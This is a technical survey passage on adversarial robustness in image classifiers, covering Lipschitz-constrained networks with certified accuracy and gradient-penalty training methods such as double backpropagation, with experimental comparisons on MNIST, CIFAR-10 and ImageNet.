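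They also compared their local bound with a global one, which holds for the whole input space. They argued that a good classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global bound mostly reflects the sharp transitions. In their networks, the guarantees from the global bound were on average 13% to 69% as large as those from the local bound, depending on the dataset and training method. They concluded that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks.

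### The Lipschitz constant

Later work nevertheless made global bounds useful, by building networks around them. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that its vector of logits can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere. If we measure both in l2, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the logits by at most $L\epsilon$. The movement that hurts most lowers the correct logit and raises one rival by the same amount, $L\epsilon/\sqrt{2}$ each, so the margin falls by at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. The answer cannot change if

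$$\text{margin} \ >\ \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

For a network with $L = 1$, a margin of 0.71 is enough for the usual l2 budget of 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the check takes a single forward pass once $L$ is known. The check certifies that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate covering the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness.

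Every ordinary feed-forward network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, but finding it is NP-hard, as *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes. The largest gradient norm over the training images is not a reliable substitute. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that it can grossly underestimate $L$, because $L$ depends on the gradient everywhere.

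An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. The most a linear layer can stretch an l2 distance is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never increases distance. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound. It is usually far too large, because it is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the constant is still 1 but the product is over a million.

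*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a provably better bound than the simple product, but its evaluation still uses global constants, which can be conservative.

Even a tighter bound would not give an ordinary network a useful guarantee. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate could exceed that distance. With a margin of only 0.34, a network with $L = 1$ certifies a distance of about 0.24 around the same image.

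### Building a network with a known constant

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever happens during training. But capping the spectral norms at 1 still lets layers shrink the differences between inputs. If 20 layers each shrink them by 10%, only 12% remains at the output, and the margins become too small to certify much. Most designs therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so it neither amplifies perturbations nor shrinks the differences between inputs.

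Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. An early approach, Parseval networks, added a penalty to the training loss that grows as $W^\top W$ departs from the identity matrix. The resulting weights are only approximately orthogonal, so there is no strict bound. Many later methods train free parameters $\theta$ and compute the weights with a formula whose output always satisfies the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square $\theta$, so ordinary gradient descent can train $\theta$.

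Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead changed the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The update uses a matrix exponential, and because the updates are small, the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. Resetting each weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. They also replaced convolutions with shifts of the image. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the borders preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

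Attention layers, the core of transformers, do not fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Constraining $L$ limits the gradient everywhere, so $\omega$ is no longer needed. Of the three quantities in Finlay and Oberman's condition, only the margin is left for training to enlarge. A common way to enlarge it is to subtract $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The loss for an image is then low only if its margin exceeds what the certificate requires.

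The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. The power method, a popular algorithm for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates $L$ and overstates the certified distance. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

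### What the constraint rules out

A constrained network might be too simple to classify well. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, made this objection precise, and their example is the absolute value function. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

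The first layer turns $x$ into $x$ and $-x$, and the second adds the results. In the l-infinity norm, their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 2, so the product bound is 2.

Huster and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights does better. For a function on a line, they add the sizes of all its changes in slope to its steepness at each end. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the steepness is 1 at each end, so the total is 4. They showed that a ReLU network with a product bound of $k$ can have a total of at most $2k$, so $|x|$ needs a bound of at least 2. Each extra rise and fall in a zigzag adds 4 to the total, so the bound it needs grows without limit, although its true Lipschitz constant stays at 1. Training a network to have a low product bound therefore penalises changes in slope, even where they do no harm to robustness.

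In experiments on MNIST, increasing the penalty on the product bound enlarged the certified region at first, but further increases only reduced accuracy. This happened on the training images as well as the test images, which suggests that the networks were too limited to fit the data.

They still considered Lipschitz constants a possible route to robustness. If images of different classes are always more than a distance $c$ apart, a function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ can classify all of them correctly and withstand any perturbation smaller than $c/2$. They measured that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class in l-infinity distance. In principle, some classifier is therefore provably robust on those images up to 0.196, or 50/255, about six times the usual budget. The function in their proof measures distances to stored images, and they expected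 it to do badly on new ones. But the proof shows that the obstacle is the family of networks, so they called for a family that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and whose constant could be tightly bounded.

Brau and colleagues describe two responses. In one, Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Sorting $x$ and $-x$ puts $|x|$ first, and the next layer selects that value, so both layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anil and colleagues proved that such networks can approximate any Lipschitz function, but the proof is for l-infinity and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm that most certificates use.

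Murari and colleagues kept the ReLU and used residual layers, which subtract a correction from their input. Such a layer with a single neuron can compute $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$ and again has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They proved that, on a bounded region, these networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Huster and colleagues' objection therefore applies to plain ReLU networks with product bounds, not to constrained networks in general. But the approximation results cover only functions with a single output, and they do not guarantee that a network of practical size exists or that training will find it.

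### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has the best results for l2 certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The table compares it with Lai and colleagues' BRONet, published in 2025. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
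| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Both CIFAR-10 networks also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

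Even the largest of these distances, 108/255, is an l2 length of 0.42, slightly below the usual l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 certificate would have to reach 1.74, about four times as far, to cover every perturbation that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The 55.8% is therefore not comparable with the best adversarially trained network's 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Certificates for l-infinity need their own methods, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based ones as the undisputed state of the art for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 too.

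The main alternative for l2 certificates is randomised smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks the two approaches together as the current leaders. Smoothing does better at larger distances on ImageNet. At an l2 distance of 1, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters, trained for that distance, certifies 22.4% of images. Smoothing combined with adversarial training certifies 45.0%, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). But smoothing needs tens of thousands of evaluations per image, and each certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

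## How a gradient penalty is computed and trained

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the norm of the input gradient at the training images. It works with almost any network, while a Lipschitz certificate needs a specially built one. Unlike the certificate, which holds everywhere, the penalty gives no guarantee for inputs between the training images. It also complicates training, because reducing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the network's weights.

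### Double backpropagation

The method is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced it as double backpropagation, to help networks carry over what they had learned from training data to test data. They reasoned that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. The objective in its usual form is

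$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass gives the input gradient $g$.
3. The program squares and adds the entries of $g$ to get the penalty.
4. A second differentiation finds how the loss plus the penalty changes with each weight, and the optimiser updates the weights.

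The second differentiation works because $g$ is itself computed from the weights. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) treats the forward pass followed by the backward pass as one network of twice the depth. Backpropagation through this network first retraces the backward pass, from the pixels to the loss, and then retraces the forward pass. Every weight appears in both halves, so its update has two parts. Etmann counts $4L-1$ large linear operations per step for a network with $L$ layers, compared with $2L-1$ in ordinary training.

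A classifier with one pixel and one weight shows the two parts. Let the margin be $wx$ and let $p = 1/(1+e^{wx})$ be the probability of the wrong class. The input gradient is $-pw$, so the penalty is $p^2w^2$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,p^2w^2 = 2wp^2 - 2w^2p^2\,x(1-p)$$

The first term comes from the weight's role in the backward pass, and the second from its effect on $p$ in the forward pass. At $x = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the first term is larger, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the weight. At $w = 2$, the second term is larger, so training can reduce the penalty by raising the weight instead. A larger weight makes the margin more sensitive to the pixel, but it also makes the classifier more confident, which shrinks the gradient of the loss.

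### Replacing the second differentiation

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks and estimated the gradient norm from two values of the loss instead. Their algorithm does the following for each image in a batch:

1. Compute the input gradient $g = \nabla_x \ell(x)$.
2. Set $d = g/\|g\|_2$, or $d = 0$ if the gradient is zero.
3. Treat $d$ as a constant from here on.
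4. Take a step of length $h$ along it, to $z = x + hd$.
5. Compute the penalty $R = \left(\dfrac{\ell(z)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$.
6. Update the weights using the gradient of $\ell(x) + \lambda R$.

The penalty is computed only from loss values, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. The direction $d$ also depends on the weights, but it can be held fixed because the term this omits from the derivative is zero. Since $d$ has fixed length and points along the gradient $g$, a small change in its direction does not change $g\cdot d$ to first order.

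For l-infinity attacks, step 2 becomes $d = \mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. The penalty then approximates $\|g\|_1^2/N$, so $\lambda$ must be chosen to offset the factor of $1/N$.

The estimate is not exact, and Finlay and Oberman argue that its error helps. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, a Taylor expansion gives

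$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} \approx \|g\|_2 + \frac{h}{2}\,d^\top H d$$

The last term, which an exact gradient penalty does not have, is half the step times the curvature along $d$. If the gradient norm is 0.6 and the curvature is 20, a step of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.7, so training pushes down the curvature as well as the gradient. In terms of the earlier guarantee, the estimate can exceed the true norm by at most $\omega(h)/h$, and lowering the penalty tends to lower $\omega(h)$ too.

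However, this pressure acts in only one direction and only over the distance $h$. Finlay and Oberman used $h = 0.01$, a fiftieth of the usual l2 budget, so the penalty does not discourage the loss from bending upwards further out.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) later returned to exact double backpropagation in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used it to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, so size alone no longer rules out the method.

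### Deriving the penalty from an attack

Drucker and Le Cun had no attacker in mind, but the same penalty follows from adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start from a common recipe that trains on the average of the loss at the clean image and the loss at a perturbed copy. To first order, the worst perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*$, so

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x+\delta) \ \approx\ L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

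With FGSM images, this is an l1 gradient penalty of weight $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.35 and a gradient with an l1 norm of 20. At a budget of 8/255, the predicted loss after the attack is 0.98. The average of the clean and attacked losses is then 0.66, so the penalty adds 0.31 to the clean loss. Training only on perturbed images doubles the weight to $\epsilon$.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and the l1 norm of the input gradient. They multiply the cross-entropy by 0.8 and the norm by 1.2 times the perturbation budget of 4/255, with a correction for pixel scaling. Since 1.2 is 1.5 times 0.8, to first order they trained against an attack of 1.5 times the budget, or 6/255.

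The finite-difference method is closely related to one-step adversarial training. For an l-infinity defence, its point $z$ is an FGSM image with a tiny perturbation budget, about 0.05/255 for CIFAR-10. Both methods use the rise in loss along the sign of the gradient, but they measure it at very different distances from the input, so they are no longer equivalent when the loss curves between those distances.

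Training with random noise also amounts to a gradient penalty, but a much weaker one, because the first-order effects of noise cancel on average. Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop's 1995 result that Gaussian noise acts like a penalty on the gradient's squared l2 norm, with a weight proportional to the variance of the noise. If the gradient in the example is spread evenly over 3,072 values, its squared l2 norm is 0.13. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 has a variance of about 0.001, so it adds roughly 0.0001 to the loss, compared with 0.31 for the FGSM images.

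The adversarial derivation gives the plain norm, but many methods penalise its square. Finlay and Oberman obtain the square by changing the attacker's limit. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker may go any distance $r$ but pays a price of $r^2/(2\tau)$, so a larger $\tau$ makes distance cheaper. Suppose the linear-approximation error is at most $Cr^2/2$, where $C$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The attacker's net gain is then at most

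$$r\,\|g\|_* + \frac{C r^2}{2} - \frac{r^2}{2\tau}$$

This is largest at $r = \tau\|g\|_*/(1-\tau C)$, where it equals

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|g\|_*^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau C}$$

The result holds only if $\tau$ is less than $1/C$. For larger $\tau$, the increase in loss from curvature grows faster than the penalty on the perturbation's size, and the bound becomes infinite. In practice, researchers choose $\lambda$ directly, so they don't need to know $\tau$ or $C$.

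Penalizing the gradient norm and penalizing its square affect images differently. An attacker who moves every image the same fixed distance does harm proportional to the gradient norm. If the attacker is instead penalized for distance, it moves images further where the gradient is larger, so doubling the norm quadruples the harm. The squared penalty therefore acts mainly on the images with the largest gradients and hardly affects those whose gradients are already small.

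### Which gradient to penalise

So far the penalty has acted on the gradient of the loss, which is a single vector per image. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the gradient of every logit. They compare this with the loss gradient and with Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, which uses the differences between the logits' gradients. For $K$ classes, the two logit penalties are built on

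$$\text{Jacobian: } \sum_{k}\|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{cross-Lipschitz: } \sum_{j,k}\|\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_j\|_2^2$$

Three invented cases with one pixel and three classes show how they differ. The first column gives the slopes of the logits for the correct class and the two other classes.

| Slopes (correct, rival, rival) | Rivals' probabilities | Squared loss gradient | Jacobian | Cross-Lipschitz |
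|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 3, 0 | 0.001 each | 0.00008 | 18 | 108 |
| 0, 3, −3 | 0.2 each | 0 | 18 | 108 |
| 3, 3, 3 | any | 0 | 27 | 0 |

In the first row, the margin over one rival can fall at a rate of 6, but the loss gradient is nearly zero because it weights each rival by its probability. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore barely constrains the logits' slopes where the network is confident. In the second row, brightening the pixel favors one rival and darkening it favors the other. Their contributions to the loss gradient cancel, although a change in either direction reduces the margin.

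The logit penalties respond to both cases. In the third row, all the logits rise together, so the answer cannot change, but the Jacobian penalty is at its highest. The cross-Lipschitz penalty ignores this shared slope and depends only on differences between the logits' slopes, which can affect the margin. Neither logit penalty fixes the overall scale of the logits, so a network can lower either penalty by shrinking its margins. Only the cross-entropy term counteracts this.

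Jakubovitz and Giryes justify their choice by estimating that, to first order, the l2 distance to the nearest error is at least the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the Jacobian sum above. They apply the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so that it can improve existing networks. Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer generally gave less robustness.

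They also argue that their penalty takes less computation, since it needs $K$ norms while the cross-Lipschitz penalty needs $K(K-1)/2$, or 45 for ten classes. The actual saving is smaller, because both penalties can be computed from the same $K$ gradients. The cross-Lipschitz sum equals $2K$ times the Jacobian sum computed after subtracting the average gradient from each logit's gradient.

Computing those $K$ gradients takes up the larger share of the computation. Etmann points out that a Jacobian penalty requires a separate run of double backpropagation for each class, or a thousand runs on ImageNet. For ReLU networks, Etmann saves almost a third of the operations by adding up the classes' contributions before one shared final pass. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a random estimate, which takes even less computation. For a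 vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers, the average of $\|Jv\|^2$ is exactly $\|J\|_F^2$, so one random direction gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, whatever the number of classes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that depends only on the gradient's direction. The penalty is lower when a logit gradient lines up with the edges in the image, as the gradients of robust networks tend to do. This produced some robustness, though less than penalising the norm. When they aligned the gradient's absolute values instead, training produced a gradient that matched the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

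### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly change where the penalty applies or avoid the input gradient altogether. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to robots instead of image classifiers, during the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Its penalty is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the robot's action with respect to what the robot observes. This is the usual loss gradient with the action in place of the label. *RobustVLA* caps the penalty to keep training stable, but the penalty is constant above the cap, so it stops reducing the gradient where the gradient is largest. The method is designed to handle noise in the observations, not attacks.

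Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function at a neuron's input $z_i^{(\ell)}$, and $W_i^{(\ell)}$ holds the neuron's incoming weights. The inner sum is the squared Jacobian norm of one layer. A forward pass supplies everything in the formula, so the method needs no double backpropagation. However, like a product of spectral norms, the penalty does not account for one layer undoing the stretching of another. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest, so the formula reduces to a penalty on the weights of active neurons. Martnishn tested the method with wrong labels and random noise, and warns against assuming the results carry over to adversarial perturbations.

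*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) argues that when adversarial perturbations are small in l2, there is no need to search for the directions to which a network is most sensitive. The method instead computes a new set of these directions at each training step and penalises the network's response along them, without differentiating with respect to the input. Multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

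### ReLU and smooth activations

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the pixels. The logits' gradients are therefore constant inside a region and change abruptly at its border, where some neuron switches on or off. The loss gradient varies within a region only because the class probabilities change.

Changing the weights moves these borders. When a border passes over a training image, the loss changes continuously but the gradient penalty jumps, and the penalty's derivative does not reflect the jump. The logit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+b)$ at $x = 1$ is an example. With $b = -2.99$, the neuron is just active, the logit is 0.02, its slope is 6 and the squared penalty is 36. With $b = -3.01$, the neuron is off, and both the logit and the penalty are zero. The penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero on both sides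 of the jump, so it cannot guide an optimiser towards this improvement or away from the same jump in the other direction.

GELU, a common activation in transformers, resembles ReLU but bends gradually around zero. With GELU in the same example, the slope of the logit falls from 3.05 to 2.95 and the penalty from 9.29 to 8.71. The penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is about 29, which correctly predicts this change. Double backpropagation computes this derivative using the activation's second derivative, which appears when the calculation goes back through the forward pass. ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so this term is zero.

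Etmann considers the jumps a minor problem in practice. Training averages the penalty over a batch, the images cross borders at different times, and a small experiment showed that the average is much smoother than the penalty for one image. But averaging does not correct the derivative. In the example, $b$ determines how many images activate the neuron, so the average penalty depends on $b$. The derivative of each image's penalty with respect to $b$ is still zero, so the average of these derivatives is also zero.

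Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU (another smooth activation). They briefly retrained every version, including the original, to restore accuracy, then trained copies of each with the same gradient penalty. The ReLU network could not fit the objective, and its clean accuracy fell to 17%, while the GELU network reached 60%. The choice of activation made little difference under adversarial training, which fits the explanation because adversarial training needs only first derivatives of a continuous loss.

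Finlay and Oberman nevertheless trained ordinary ReLU networks with their finite-difference penalty. The finite step $h$ may have helped. If a neuron is active at $x$ but not at $x + hd$, the difference between the two losses depends on that neuron's bias, so the optimiser gets some information about the border where the neuron switches on or off. A weaker penalty would also make the jumps at these borders less harmful.

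Training with a gradient penalty is difficult even when the network has smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin transformer, whose average l1 gradient norm is about 3,900 after ordinary training, compared with 37 after adversarial training. A penalty added to an ordinarily trained network is therefore very large at first and then changes rapidly. They found that smooth networks collapsed unless training used an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and began with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They suggest that this sensitivity may be another reason earlier attempts with gradient penalties were inconclusive.

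## What gradient penalties have achieved in experiments

Gradient penalties worked much better against adversarial perturbations in 2024 than in the first tests in 2017, but the results still depend on the attack and the perturbation budget. The early penalised networks mainly resisted images made to fool other networks. The best recent one comes within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet, under much stronger attacks than the early tests used.

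### Transferred attacks on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and notMNIST (letters). On each dataset, they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: with no defence, with defensive distillation, with FGSM adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, and with a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the input gradient. They then used FGSM to make adversarial images from each network and tested all four networks on all of the images. An attack is called transferred when its images were made from a different network than the one being tested.

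The penalised networks resisted adversarial images transferred from other networks best when the perturbations were large. For perturbations up to 0.3, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better. But the penalised networks looked vulnerable to images made from their own gradients, and those images also fooled all the other networks. If the gradients were masked, we would expect transferred images to do more harm than images made from the network's own gradients. The penalised networks' gradients were therefore still useful to an attacker, and these networks' accuracy on transferred images overstates their robustness.

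Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the penalty weight in a way that favoured the transferred test. Among weights that kept at least 97% of the accuracy on normal validation images, they took the one that gave the best results on black-box FGSM images. They might have chosen a different weight if they had selected for white-box accuracy.

On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box FGSM and against adversarial images transferred from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. No network was robust to adversarial images transferred from a penalised network.

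A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and changes of that size can alter what a picture shows. Ross and Doshi-Velez encountered this problem with two stronger attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong label. One changes one or two pixels at a time, and the other repeats a targeted version of the FGSM step. Some of the images that fooled the penalised networks resembled the wrong digit, so counting them as errors would have been misleading.

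They therefore showed 30 such images to each of 11 people and asked which digits a reasonable classifier might choose. The table shows the share of images for which people thought the attacker's digit was the most plausible, and the share for which they thought the network's mistake was reasonable.

| Network attacked | People fooled: MNIST | People fooled: SVHN | Mistake reasonable: MNIST | Mistake reasonable: SVHN |
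|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

A network is resisting an attack if the attacker has to turn a 3 into something like an 8 to fool it, so the study is weak evidence that the penalty does more than hide the gradient. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The study also counted a mistake as reasonable if the person couldn't recognise any digit, and it left out adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under a multi-step attack with a small, fixed limit on the size of the perturbation would have been stronger evidence.

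The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM adversarial training nearly tripled it.

### CIFAR-10 under four attacks

Finlay and Oberman tested their finite-difference penalty much more severely. They attacked 1,000 random images in four ways and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The attacks were:

- PGD
- the Carlini-Wagner attack, which builds information about the class boundary into its loss
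- the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients
- the LogBarrier attack, which does not depend on the gradient near the original image

PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but for a significant share of images, one of the other three attacks found a smaller one. Using PGD alone would therefore have made the networks look more robust than they were.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity budgets. Both penalties act on the squared l1 norm, and adversarial training uses seven PGD steps.

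| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty "competitive" with adversarial training and put its disadvantage at about 5%. Their assessment is fair for perturbations of size 2/255, where the stronger penalty trails the best adversarially trained network by 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 images in 1,000, which could be due to chance. "Competitive" is too generous at 8/255, where the gap is 12.7 points.

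The network adversarially trained at 2/255 makes fewer errors than the strongly penalised network in every column, including on clean images, so the penalty's only advantage over it is that training takes less than half as long. Compared with the network adversarially trained at 8/255, the strongly penalised network makes fewer errors on clean images and at 2/255, but more at 8/255.

For l2 attacks, Finlay and Oberman report that the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.12 for the undefended network, 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255, and 0.81 for a network with a strong l2 penalty. The comparison between the last two is uneven because the adversarial training used l-infinity perturbations, so only the penalised network was trained for the norm used in the test. The penalised network also had a higher clean error than the adversarially trained one, at 20.3%.

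These two networks had very similar gradients. The average l2 norm was 0.35 with the penalty and 0.40 with adversarial training, and both had an estimated $\omega(0.5)$ of 0.02. Adversarial training therefore shrank the gradient and the linear-approximation error nearly as much as the penalty did, without penalising either directly. We would expect this if the penalty approximates adversarial training to first order.

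Finlay and Oberman also tested the l2-penalised network with randomised smoothing. At an l2 distance of 0.25, smoothing certified 53% of images for the penalised network and 10% for the undefended one. The best dedicated smoothing method at the time certified 74%. These certificates apply to the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to its prediction on the image itself. Still, a network whose gradient was small only at the training images would be unlikely to do so well.

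The results on ImageNet were weaker. A ResNet-50 with a strong l2 penalty took 34 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended one. The penalty raised top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, from 6.9% to 10.3% on clean images. At 2/255 it reduced the error from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 the error was still 95.9%. Finlay and Oberman did not have the computing resources for multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so they could not compare the penalty with it.

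### A vision transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made that comparison five years later using Swin-B, the base size of the Swin transformer. They trained it either with an exact penalty on the l1 norm of the input gradient or with adversarial training that used three PGD steps at 4/255. Both methods started from a network already trained on clean images. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack, and the times are for one batch on the same eight processors.

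| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network, trained without perturbed images, trails the adversarially trained network by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, but has slightly higher clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may be small partly because adversarial training at those budgets might do better there. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results support this caution. At 2/255, the error rate of their network trained for that budget was 6 points lower than that of the one trained for 8/255.

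They also ran PGD with 100 steps at budgets up to 32/255. The gap grew with the budget at first but stayed below ten points, and the accuracy of both networks fell smoothly towards zero.

The penalty takes about 63% as long per batch as adversarial training with three attack steps. If each forward or backward run counts as one pass, ordinary training takes two passes per batch, the penalty takes five, and adversarial training takes eight, because each attack step adds two. The penalty saves more time when adversarial training uses more attack steps. With seven steps, adversarial training would take 16 passes, more than three times as many as the penalty.

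FGSM adversarial training is the obvious alternative to the penalty because it would take only four forward or backward passes per training step and has the same first-order approximation as the l1 penalty. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on Swin-B, with a random starting point for the attack, training collapsed partway through. After 57 epochs, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under PGD with 100 steps. Shortly before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network, whose training never collapsed.

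The penalised network's robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and the penalised network was more accurate on images transferred from the adversarially trained network (63.6%) than on PGD images made against itself (54%).

On CIFAR-10, a small residual network trained with a gradient penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty and 69.8% with adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network is a weak baseline, slightly less robust than Mądry and colleagues' much older network and far less robust than the best on the leaderboard.

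### How much the activation function matters

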